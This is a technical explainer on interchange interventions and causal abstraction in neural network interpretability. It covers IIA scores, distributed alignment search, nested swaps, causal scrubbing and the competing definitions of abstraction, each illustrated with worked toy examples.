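# Which high-level interventions interchange tests of neural networks can probe, and what a pass certifies

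## How an interchange test works

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a simple account of how a neural network works. The experimenter runs the network on one input, copies part of its internal state into a run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, use it to look beyond the network's answers. Correct answers alone reveal little about how a network reached them, since many different computations produce the same answers.

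A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers. Each number, or activation, belongs to one neuron, and a fixed formula computes it from the numbers in the layer before. The experimenter can read every activation and formula, but thousands of multiplications are not a usable explanation. An interchange test checks whether a much smaller description, with a few named variables, is true of the network.

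### Causal models and hard interventions

The small description and the network are both causal models. A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a rule that sets the variable's value based on the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and on the knob's setting. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the mechanisms give a high flame and well-done meat.

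A hard intervention, written do(X = x), fixes a variable at a chosen value regardless of its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. Under do(Flame = low), the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the intervention cuts the flame off from its causes and changes only what lies downstream. Observing a low flame suggests that the knob is turned down, but setting the flame low by other means gives no information about the knob.

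A network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the formulas that compute them. A hard intervention overwrites some activations partway through a run, and the later layers then use the new values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that an experimenter can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, unlike in the weather, brains or economies, which scientists also try to simplify. The network is the low-level model. The high-level model is a small causal model with readable variables that someone proposes as a description of what the network computes.

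### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues work through the theory on a toy problem. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, which form two pairs. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one matches. The natural high-level model has four input variables X1 to X4, two intermediate variables and an output:

- Y1, "first pair equal", is True when X1 = X2.
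- Y2, "second pair equal", is True when X3 = X4.
- Z, the answer, is True when Y1 = Y2.

Other models solve the task just as well. One stores only the identity of the first shape and does all the comparing in the last step. A network that performs the task perfectly might implement either model, or a different one.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand as the low-level model. It receives each shape as two numbers, (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle and (−0.812, 0.456) for a square. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons. Neurons 1 to 4 depend only on the first pair of shapes, and neurons 5 to 8 only on the second.

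An alignment between the two models is the claim that certain activations stand for a certain high-level variable, together with a map from the activations' values to the variable's values. In the hand-built network, neurons 1 to 4 stand for Y1 and neurons 5 to 8 stand for Y2.

### One swap, worked through

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. It is a hard intervention that runs a model on the base input while fixing part of the model's state to the value that part takes on the source input. The experimenter performs it on both models and compares their outputs.

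In this example, the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), a slight variant of a pair that Geiger and colleagues use. Copying Y1 from the source in the high-level model gives the following.

| Run | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | True | False | False |
| Source alone | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y1 copied from the source | False | False | True |

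So the prediction is True, although each input on its own gives False. This makes the pair a fairly demanding test, because a network would output False if it ignored the pasted activations or repeated the source's answer.

Now the network. Neurons 1 to 4 hold the positive parts of the differences between the two shapes' numbers, taken in both directions. On the base, where the first two shapes match, all four neurons are zero. On the source they hold (0, 0.123, 1.494, 0), which sums to 1.617. Write p for this sum and q for the sum over neurons 5 to 8. The later layers compute the score |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q), where ε is a small positive number. The score is above zero exactly when one pair matches and the other does not, so a positive score means False. (The published formula puts this score under the label True, which would reverse the answers; it looks like a slip.)

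On the base alone, p is 0 and q is 1.617, so the score is 1.617ε and the network outputs False. After the paste, p and q are both 1.617, so the score is well below zero and the network outputs True, as predicted.

One successful swap is weak evidence, and this one would not reveal a backwards alignment. Suppose a tester wrongly took neurons 1 to 4 to stand for Y2. Copying Y2 from the source makes both intermediate variables True, so the backwards alignment also predicts True. A different source, (square, triangle, triangle, square), distinguishes the two alignments. Neither of its pairs matches, so the right alignment predicts True and the backwards one predicts False. Testers therefore run many swaps.

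### The score

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested swaps on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all pairs of inputs. Let D be the test set, the inputs from which the tester draws bases b and sources s. Let H be the high-level model with variable Y, and N the network with the aligned group of activations G. Then

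$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{Y\leftarrow Y(s)}(b) = N_{G\leftarrow G(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not, after translating the network's raw output into an answer. The equality task has 81 possible inputs and so 6,561 pairs for each intermediate variable. Setting both variables at once takes two sources and raises the count to 531,441. For larger tasks testers sample. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on answers.

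The 2022 paper also gives a small example of a network that answers all four possible inputs correctly but fails the interchange test. The network takes two truth values p and q, with 1 for True and 0 for False, and should output True only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons compute h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs True when their sum is greater than 1. The high-level model keeps p and q in separate variables, which the alignment assigns to h1 and h2. Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and the first variable is copied from the source into the base. Both high-level variables are now True, so the high-level model predicts True. But the network's hidden neurons sum to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs False. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

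A score of 81.25% is less impressive than it sounds, because many swaps are easy to pass. On the equality task with three shapes, the base and the source have the same value of Y1 in five pairs out of nine. Copying Y1 then changes nothing, so the predicted output is the base's own answer. In a network that answers correctly, a group of neurons with no influence on the output would therefore score about 56%. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) scores the pairs where the copied variable changes separately from those where it stays the same, which seems the better practice.

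IIA has a second limit, which holds at any score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) stresses that IIA compares the network with only the high-level model's output under the intervention, not with that model's variables, mechanisms or the connections among them. Chang and colleagues note that a high score supports an alignment on the pairs tested but doesn't establish constructive abstraction, in which every corresponding intervention has corresponding effects. A weaker relation, interchange abstraction, requires this agreement only for swaps.

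### Swapping directions instead of neurons

So far each variable has had its own neurons, but trained networks are rarely organized this way. A neuron often helps represent several things, and a single variable is often spread over many neurons, so copying whole neurons carries over unrelated information or misses part of the variable.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses another network for "both are true" to show the problem. Its hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs True when h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, and it is also correct on all four inputs. The base (False, True) has hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (True, True) has hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first variable from the source into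 the base should give True, because both variables are then True. But copying the first neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs False.

The network does keep its two inputs apart, only along tilted axes. A distributed interchange intervention takes that into account:

1. Rotate both hidden states into new coordinates. Undoing the 20-degree turn makes the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1).
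2. Copy the chosen coordinate from the source to the base, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate back. The hidden state is now (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the network outputs True as predicted.

If h is the hidden state and R is the rotation, the new state is R⁻¹(P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s)), where b is the base input, s is the source input, P₁ keeps the coordinates to copy, and P₀ keeps the rest. This is an ordinary swap in the rotated coordinates, but it is no longer a hard intervention on individual neurons, since each neuron ends up with a mixture of base and source values.

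Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so the 2023 paper finds one by distributed alignment search. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation step by step until the swaps come out as closely as possible to what the high-level model predicts. On a network trained on hierarchical equality, the model with both equality variables reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer, but only about 50%, which is chance, in the third. A brute-force search for the best match without any rotation reached 60%, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest set of whole neurons gave 73%. These figures are the best of three attempts, measured on the same data that trained the rotation. Researchers now regularly use the method on language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 paper, uses it to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.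 Learned non-linear maps can also take the place of rotations.

The 60% may be due more to the search than to the network, because that baseline tried only windows of neighbouring neurons. Chang and colleagues recently got 99.3% on their own equality network by combining individual neurons without learning a rotation, compared with 99.7% for learned rotations on the same network. However, their procedure also scales the copied difference up or down, so a neuron can fall short of the source's value or overshoot it. In plain swapping, every copied value is one that the network took on some input.

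### Where the method came from, and why it needs no map by hand

In the first of these experiments, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) examined how networks combine word meanings with negation when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Interventions on the language model BERT showed that, on parts of the dataset, its internal causes and effects mirrored those of a simple algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general procedure in which a researcher writes down a high-level model, searches for activations that might represent its variables, and tests each candidate with swaps. Its teaching example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If the network works this way, copying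 the partial sum from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The paper contrasts this procedure with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read information off the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. The 2022 paper then added the score, and the 2023 paper added the rotation.

An alignment includes a map from activation values to the values of a high-level variable. Much of the method's appeal is that the tester does not have to write out this map, which would be impossible for a sizable network. Instead, the tester copies Y1 in the high-level model and neurons 1 to 4 in the network from runs on the same source input. Whatever values the neurons held on that input then count as the value Y1 had. Geiger and colleagues define the map this way in their 2025 paper. The tester states which activations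 go with which variable and how to read the inputs and outputs, and running the two models determines how their values correspond.

In the hand-built network, the nine possible first pairs put neurons 1 to 4 into seven different states. The state with four zeros maps to True, and the other six, one for each ordered pair of different shapes, map to False. These seven states are the group's realised values, the ones it takes on at least one input of the test set. The map is undefined for any other setting of the four neurons. If two inputs produced the same activations but different values of the high-level variable, no consistent map would exist, and the alignment would be wrong.

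A map that covers only realised values limits which interventions the tester can try. The talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* treats this limit as a defining feature of the method. A swap sets activations to values that some real input produces, whereas steering pushes activations in a chosen direction and may produce values that no input does. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only swaps. But by definition, a hard intervention can set any variable in the high-level model to any value in its range, alone or in combination with others, even if no input would produce that result.

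## Listing the interventions that a test set can reach

A tester can work out how many of these interventions the swaps will cover before running the network, because the reachable interventions depend only on the high-level model and the test set. A few lines of code can list them for a small high-level model.

Run the high-level model on every input in the test set D and note the values that each variable takes. These are the variable's realised values:

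$$R_X(D)=\{X(s) : s\in D\}$$

A swap of X pairs any base in D with any value in R_X(D). If the tester copies several variables at once, each from a source of its own, the choices are independent. The reachable interventions are then all the combinations in

$$D\times R_{X_1}(D)\times\cdots\times R_{X_k}(D)$$

Two variables copied together from one source act as a single variable whose value is a pair, and only pairs that some input in D produces are available. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* describes the same restriction in general terms, using interchange tests with one base and n sources, where each source supplies one group of variables.

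The formula assumes that the tester tries every base with every source, but some testers don't. *Arithmetic in the Wild* defines both abstraction and IIA relative to a chosen dataset of input pairs. The list then has at most one entry per pair in that dataset, even if other pairings of the same inputs could add more.

### The same list in the network

In the network, the limit comes from the alignment's map, which Geiger and colleagues state as Definition 47 of their 2025 paper. For a group of activations aligned with a variable Y, and a state z of that group,

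$$\tau_Y(z)=\begin{cases}Y(x) & \text{if some input } x \text{ puts the group in state } z\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The definition ranges over every input the network accepts, but a tester who runs only D knows this partial map only on the states that D realises. Geiger and colleagues remark that the restriction "greatly constrains" which interventions on the network correspond to high-level ones: the tester can interpret swaps and nothing else. (Anyone looking up the passage in the journal version, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), will find it under Remark 47.)

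Most of the swaps counted for the hierarchical equality task, 81² for each intermediate variable and 81³ for both at once, are duplicates in the high-level model. Y1 has only two values, so its 81² swaps amount to 162 distinct interventions, and the 81³ double swaps amount to 324. Together, the swaps still cover every hard intervention on Y1, Y2 or both, for each of the 81 inputs.

The swaps cover the network's states much less completely. Neurons 1 to 4 take only seven states across the test inputs, and so do neurons 5 to 8, so half a million double swaps put the eight neurons into just 49 of infinitely many possible states. All 49 also occur on ordinary inputs, because any first pair of shapes can appear with any second pair. In this hand-built network, copying neurons 1 to 4 gives exactly the same hidden layer as running the network on the source's first pair and the base's second pair.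 Its perfect score therefore follows from its wiring and its correct answers on ordinary inputs. In a trained network, neurons 1 to 4 might depend on all four shapes, so the same swaps can produce states that no ordinary input does, and therefore test more.

### A test set on which a constant answer passes

With a less complete test set, the high-level list also misses some interventions. Take two inputs x and y, each 0, 1 or 2. The high-level model has a variable P that copies x, a variable Q that copies y, and a sum S = P + Q. The output is 1 if S is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Let D be the set of six input pairs whose sum is at most 2.

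| Input (x, y) | P | Q | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

P and Q each take all three of their values on D. S takes only 0, 1 and 2 on D, although it can go up to 4, and only 3 and 4 lead to an output of 1. The predicted output is therefore 0 for all 36 swaps of S. A network that always outputs 0 passes all 36 and also gives the correct output on all six inputs.

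Swaps of P do better because they combine the source's x with the base's y. One input in D has y = 2, and two have y = 1. Copying P = 1 into the base with y = 2 gives a predicted output of 1. Two sources have P = 1, so that makes two swaps. Copying P = 2 into any of these three bases also gives a predicted output of 1. One source has P = 2, so that makes three more. In total, 5 of the 36 swaps have a predicted output of 1, so the constant network scores 31/36, or 86%.

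| Variables copied | Swaps | Distinct interventions | Swaps that predict 1 | Score of a network that always outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 36 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| P | 36 | 18 | 5 | 86% |
| P and Q, from one source | 36 | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| P and Q, from separate sources | 216 | 54 | 30 | 86% |

As the last two rows show, a single source supplies only the six pairs of P and Q values found in D, each of which sums to at most 2, whereas separate sources supply all nine pairs.

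For each base, a hard intervention can leave P alone or set it to one of three values, and the same goes for Q. It can leave S alone or set it to one of five values. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 interventions, including the one that leaves P, Q and S alone and excluding any that set the output variable. Swaps with separate sources reach 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. The 32 they can't reach all set S to 3 or 4.

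A score of 86% could be mistaken for that of a decent network with some noise, although this network always gives the same output. Chang and colleagues score separately the pairs in which the copied variable changes, but doing so here lowers the figure only a little. P changes in 22 of the 36 pairs, and the constant network gets 17 of those right, or 77%. It is more revealing to score only the pairs in which the predicted output differs from the base's own output. The constant network gets 0 out of 5 of these right for P, and there are no such pairs for S.

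In the extreme case, R_X(D) has a single member. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that swapping activations that are the same on every input cannot affect the network's behaviour. Including such swaps in the average raises the score without testing anything.

### When a larger test set helps

D may lack a sum of 3 because D is small, or because the process that generates the inputs never produces that sum. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They divide each variable's mechanism into cells, one for each combination of values that the variable's direct causes can take. Data from ordinary runs leave some cells empty. Collecting more data will eventually fill the cells that have a positive probability of occurring, but never the others.

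They also prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from observation alone. If two causal models both fit the data but disagree on some share of the allowed interventions, then there is a possible truth, consistent with the data, for which the method's expected error rate over interventions is at least half that share. The data affect the bound only through which cells they fill, so a larger sample of the same kind doesn't remove it. In one of their experiments, image networks trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size, made no errors on held-out pictures. When the experimenters edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones.

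In the addition example, the mechanism for S has nine cells, one for each pair of values of P and Q, and D fills six. The output's mechanism has five cells, and D fills three. If the source of the inputs never produces a sum above 2, collecting more inputs won't fill any of the remaining cells. Swapping P among the six inputs that the tester already has fills all nine cells for S, and therefore all five for the output. So a tester who finds a gap in the list should check whether swaps further upstream can fill it before collecting more data.

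The list also helps with choosing swaps. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps a set of candidate models that fit the data. It runs an intervention on which two candidates disagree, discards those that the result contradicts, and repeats until no allowed intervention separates the remaining models. If the candidates are the sum model and "always 0", none of the 36 swaps of S separates them, but a single swap that copies P = 2 into (0, 2) does. On the digit task, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 image edits per image. Its guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates, which a tester can rarely be sure of.

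### Swaps inside swaps

So far, every source run has been an ordinary run. Geiger and colleagues (Definition 45) also allow a source run to contain a swap, and they call the result a recursive interchange intervention. An ordinary swap has depth 0, and a swap of depth m + 1 copies its values from runs that contain swaps of depth m.

No input in D gives S = 4, but one level of nesting does:

1. Run the model on (0, 2) with P copied from (2, 0). P and Q are now both 2, so S is 4.
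2. Copy this S into a run on (0, 0). P and Q stay at 0 there, S is 4, and the predicted output is 1.

With nesting, a variable can take any value that its mechanism produces from the reachable values of its causes. S can therefore equal any sum p + q with p in R_P(D) and q in R_Q(D). These sums cover the whole range from 0 to 4, so all 96 settings are reachable. This works only because P and Q already take the values that a large sum needs. If D held just the four inputs in which x and y are 0 or 1, swaps of any depth would leave S at 2 or less, and the constant network would pass them all. To test S = 4, the tester would then have to set S directly, without a source.

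Nested swaps are already common under the name "path patching", which tests a connection between two parts of a network instead of a part by itself. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how the tester gives a "sender" its value from the source, optionally freezes other parts at their base values, and records the resulting value of a "receiver". The tester then runs the base again with only the receiver set to the recorded value. If both steps above used (0, 2) as the base, they would be a path patch from P to S with nothing frozen.

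Nested swaps can expose a wrong description that ordinary swaps of one variable miss. Suppose a network has neurons that hold P, Q and S correctly, but its output layer adds P and Q directly and ignores the neuron for S. The network passes every swap of P or Q, because the output layer uses the new value. It also passes all 36 ordinary swaps of S, because the high-level model always predicts 0 and the base's output is also 0. But on the nested swap in step 2, the network still outputs 0, while the high-level model predicts 1. The network fails 30 of the 216 nested swaps of this kind (six choices each for the final base, the inner base and the inner source). Ordinary swaps can also catch the error if the tester copies P and S at the same time from different sources. The high-level model then predicts 0 every time, but the output layer uses the new value of P, and again 30 of the 216 swaps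 fail.

Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same kind of network in their digit experiments. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate model relied on, the guarantees about interventions on that unit could be worthless without any warning. A later check with twenty random interventions refuted 69% of those guarantees.

### What the map should do with new values

With nesting, step 1 may leave the network's neurons for S in a state z that no input in D produces. The tester can still paste z into another run, but the map in Definition 47 gives z a meaning only if some input produces it. Definition 45 can therefore create values that Definition 47 leaves undefined.

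One solution is to look for an input outside D. The input (2, 2) also sums to 4, and if it puts the neurons in exactly the state z, the map extends without any new assumption. This is easy to arrange in a network built by hand, but in a trained network the state on (2, 2) may only be close to z, and then the definition as written doesn't let us extend the map.

Another way is to extend the map. The tester runs the same nested swap in both models and counts z as S = 4 because the high-level model has S = 4 at that point. This seems the natural reading of a recursive swap, and it gives every state produced this way a value. It also creates more opportunities for contradiction, where the same state gets two values. For example, a network's neuron for S might hold the sum but be unable to go above 3. On D the neuron holds 0, 1 or 2, and the map is consistent. Under nested swaps it holds 3 both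 when the high-level sum is 3 and when it is 4, so no consistent map exists. IIA would not reveal this, because the output depends only on whether the sum is at least 3, and the network therefore gives the predicted answer on every swap, nested or not. Changing the high-level model so that 3 and 4 count as one value fixes the problem.

A tester can also do without a map. Chang and colleagues use what they call an intervention handle, which specifies which parts of the network to modify and how, but not which activation states stand for which values. A nested swap then needs no interpretation, because the tester carries it out on both models and compares the outputs. However, a pass no longer supports any statement of the form "this state means S = 4".

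### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, makes a different trade-off. Its method swaps the activations for a variable only between inputs that agree on that variable according to the hypothesis, so no high-level value ever changes. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should leave the network's performance as it was. The method makes as many of them as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run.

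It works backwards from the output. Take (0, 2) as the reference input in the addition example, with S = 2:

1. Pick a random input in D that also has S = 2, say (1, 1), to supply the neurons for S.
2. Those neurons depend on P and Q, which are both 1 on (1, 1). Pick one input with P = 1, say (1, 0), and another with Q = 1, say (0, 1), and compute S from their activations.
3. The hypothesis implies that y is irrelevant to P. So feed the neurons for P a y from yet another random input, and treat x the same way for Q.

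Averaged over many such runs, the scrubbed network should perform as well as the original if the hypothesis is right.

The method also splits the network into a tree, in which each path from input to output has its own copy of everything along it. Suppose a component B feeds both the output and another component C, and C also receives the input directly. An ordinary swap gives B one value, which C and the output share. If the tester sets B and C from two sources, the base no longer matters, so at most two inputs affect the result. In the tree, one input can supply the B that feeds the output, a second the B that feeds C, and a third the part that C receives directly. Nested swaps can produce the same mixture, and *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes causal scrubbing as a recursive interchange procedure.

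Redwood Research mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run when it tested an account of a small language model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the account, two of the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones. A third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. On a scale from 0% (the model's performance against shuffled labels) to 100% (its original performance), the scrubbed model scored 72% under the most detailed version of the account, which was the one that mixed up to 51 inputs. It scored 88% and 84% under two less detailed versions. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and therefore has more chances to fail. Redwood Research concluded that the account was roughly right but wrong in some details.

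When a hypothesis treats several activations as unimportant, the tester must also choose whether to replace them all from one random source input or each from its own. According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, separate inputs allow strictly more swaps and so make the hypothesis more specific. By default, the method uses one random input for all the unimportant activations that feed the same component. It doesn't use a separate input for each activation, partly because the same network can be rewritten with different components, which would change the sampling, and partly to keep the mixed inputs somewhat reasonable.

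For the network that ignores its neuron for S, the false hypothesis treats the direct connections from P and Q to the output as unimportant, so causal scrubbing replaces the values they carry. If both values come from one random input in D, their sum never exceeds 2, so the output stays 0 and the hypothesis passes. If they come from separate inputs, the sum reaches 3 in 5 of the 36 combinations, and the output changes.

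Compared with ordinary swaps, causal scrubbing mixes more inputs inside the network but reaches fewer high-level interventions. It uses the high-level model only to choose sources and never intervenes on it, so it can't test what would happen under do(S = 4) or any other change of value. It also needs different inputs that share the same value of the variable being scrubbed. In D only (0, 0) has a sum of 0, so scrubbing S on that input replaces the activations with themselves. Redwood Research found the same problem in real text, where probably only one document has a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. With a continuous variable, two inputs may never have exactly the same value. A hypothesis that every stage carries the whole input permits no real swaps, so it passes automatically.

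Causal scrubbing also cannot separate two features that are perfectly correlated on the test set, because they divide the inputs into the same groups. On D, the sum S and a sum capped at 2 are identical, so either label passes for the same neurons. An ordinary swap of P from (2, 0) into (0, 2) distinguishes them, because the predicted output is 1 with the full sum and 0 with the capped one.

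## What a perfect score proves under each definition of abstraction

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues wrote that agreement on all pairs of base and source inputs is constructive abstraction, in the sense of Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Chang and colleagues deny that a high score establishes it. They disagree partly because a high score may come from only a sample of swaps, but mostly because they define abstraction differently. Researchers use at least four definitions, and a network with a perfect score, which passes every swap its test set allows, can satisfy one definition and violate another.

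A failed swap is easier to interpret than a perfect score. It refutes constructive abstraction under the tester's alignment, as Geiger and colleagues point out for the tilted "both are true" network.

### From exact transformation to interchange abstraction

All four definitions share one requirement. Let τ translate states of the network N into states of the high-level model H, and let ω translate interventions on N into interventions on H. For any intervention i, there are two routes to a high-level result. We can intervene on the network and translate the state it ends up in, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same state on every input b:

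$$\tau\big(N_i(b)\big)=H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives a medical example where this fails. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that raised it by different diets got contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on the heart. A model that keeps only the total must predict the same effect for both diets, so it can't match the detailed model.

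Their own definition, exact transformation, applies the requirement to a chosen set of interventions on each model. For example, someone in a room with two light bulbs may be able to remove the bulbs but not reach the switch, so the chosen set contains removing either bulb, both or neither. The translation ω must be surjective, meaning that every intervention in the high-level set has at least one counterpart in the low-level set. It must also preserve order. If one intervention includes all the settings of another, its translation must include all the settings of the other's translation. They compare probability distributions because their models may contain noise.

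Beckers and Halpern object that the free choice of interventions lets unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. This happens if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible outcome, because τ can then send every state to the other model's outcome. Testing with a single input is similar, because every swap copies activations onto themselves. In another example, X1 causes X2 in one model, and the two are unconnected in the other. If the allowed interventions set only X1 in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, each model counts as a description of the other, even though only one has a causal link.

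To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention translates to a high-level one only if τ maps the states it leaves possible exactly onto the states the high-level one leaves possible. In their voting example, 99 people vote, and the high-level model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates to setting that group's total. Setting one vote to yes has no translation, because it rules out a total of zero without fixing the total.

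Strong abstraction uses this derived ω. It requires agreement on every low-level intervention that has a translation, and the translations must cover every hard intervention on the high-level model. Constructive abstraction also requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable, with a map for each group. A leftover group holds the variables that the high-level model ignores. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstraction implies constructive abstraction under minor technical conditions.

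Interchange abstraction, from Definition 28 of *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, keeps the groups and maps but requires agreement only on swaps. The paper's Remark 31 relates it to constructive abstraction. A swap that copies no variables is an ordinary run, so the two models must also agree on ordinary runs. This means τ turns the network's state on any source into the high-level state on that source. If the copied variables are among those the definition compares, the value copied in the high-level model is therefore the translation of the activations copied in the network. Each swap is then a check that constructive abstraction also requires. Swaps can set different groups to states from different inputs, but they can't set a group to a state that no input produces.

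| Relation | Defined in | Interventions that must agree | Map from network states | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Rubenstein and colleagues | A chosen set | Any function on whole states | The whole high-level state |
| Strong abstraction | Beckers and Halpern | All that translate, covering every high-level intervention | Total and surjective | The whole high-level state |
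| Constructive abstraction | Beckers and Halpern | The same | Total and surjective, one map per group | The whole high-level state |
| Constructive abstraction, 2025 version | Geiger and colleagues | The same | Surjective but possibly partial, one map per group | The whole high-level state |
| Interchange abstraction | *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* | Swaps | One map per group | All variables designated as outputs |
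| IIA of 100% | Geiger and colleagues | The swaps tested | Built from the test inputs | The final output |

### Total and partial maps

A total map assigns a high-level value to every state that a group of activations could take, while a partial map leaves some states without one. The same network can count as an abstraction under one kind of map but not the other.

One example is a network with a single hidden unit, h, which is either 0 or 1 on every input. The network outputs 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2, and 0 otherwise. The high-level model has one true-or-false variable, B, and outputs 1 when B is true. Every swap passes, because copying h = 1 gives an output of 1 and copying h = 0 gives 0.

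Suppose we now set h = 3, a value no input produces. If the map sends every h above 0.5 to "true", this intervention counts as do(B = true). The high-level model predicts 1 but the network outputs 0, which refutes the abstraction. If the map covers only the values that inputs do produce, 0 and 1, setting h = 3 has no high-level counterpart, and the abstraction still holds.

This network satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definition, which requires a total map but accepts any that works. One such map takes h to true between 0.5 and 2 and to false everywhere else. The h = 3 case therefore refutes the claim that any h above 0.5 means "true", but not the claim that the network implements B under some map. The difference matters to anyone building a monitor that reads B from h with a threshold of 0.5. The swaps give no evidence about which map is right for values of h other than 0 and 1.

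No total map works for some networks, including the hand-built equality network. Its later layers output False when the score |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q) is positive, where p and q are the sums over the neurons for the first and second pair. Suppose ε is 0.1 and neurons 1 to 4 are set so that p = 0.01, a value no input produces.

- If the second pair matches, q is 0 and the score is 0.001. The network outputs False, as it should if the first pair is unequal.
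- If the second pair is a triangle and a square, q is 1.617 and the score is about 0.14. The network again outputs False, as it should if the first pair is equal.

Neither value of Y1 fits both results, so a total map has no correct value to assign to this state. Geiger and colleagues built the network to illustrate constructive abstraction, and it passes every swap. Under this alignment it still fails Beckers and Halpern's version of the definition, unless we first restrict the neurons to their realised values.

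Geiger and colleagues say they allow partial maps for flexibility. Trained networks probably require them, because some of the possible settings of their thousands of activations will almost certainly produce behaviour that matches no high-level value.

A partial map need not translate every intervention, but if a translated intervention leaves another aligned group in a state without a value, Geiger and colleagues count the comparison as a failure. In the addition example, suppose the network accepts only the six inputs whose sum is at most 2. Copying P = 2 into (0, 2) then puts the neurons for S into a state that no input produces. If the network outputs 1 as predicted, IIA counts the swap as a pass, but constructive abstraction still fails because that state has no value.

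This strictness is a serious problem for trained networks with aligned variables in successive layers. Activations are real numbers, and a swap in an early layer usually makes later activations differ at least slightly from those on any ordinary input. A map that covers only the exact realised states would be undefined on the result of nearly every swap. In practice, the map has to cover some region around each realised state, and the tester has to justify that choice of region.

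### High-level values that no input realises

Both versions of constructive abstraction require each map to be surjective, so every value of every high-level variable needs at least one network state that maps to it. Beckers and Halpern show why by copying an arbitrary model and adding a variable, X\*, that influences every other variable in the copy. The copy behaves like the original when X\* is 1 and in any way we like when X\* is 0. If τ maps every state of the original to a state with X\* = 1, the copy's behavior at X\* = 0 is never tested. Without surjectivity, the original could therefore count as an implementation of the copy, whatever mechanisms we chose for X\* = 0.

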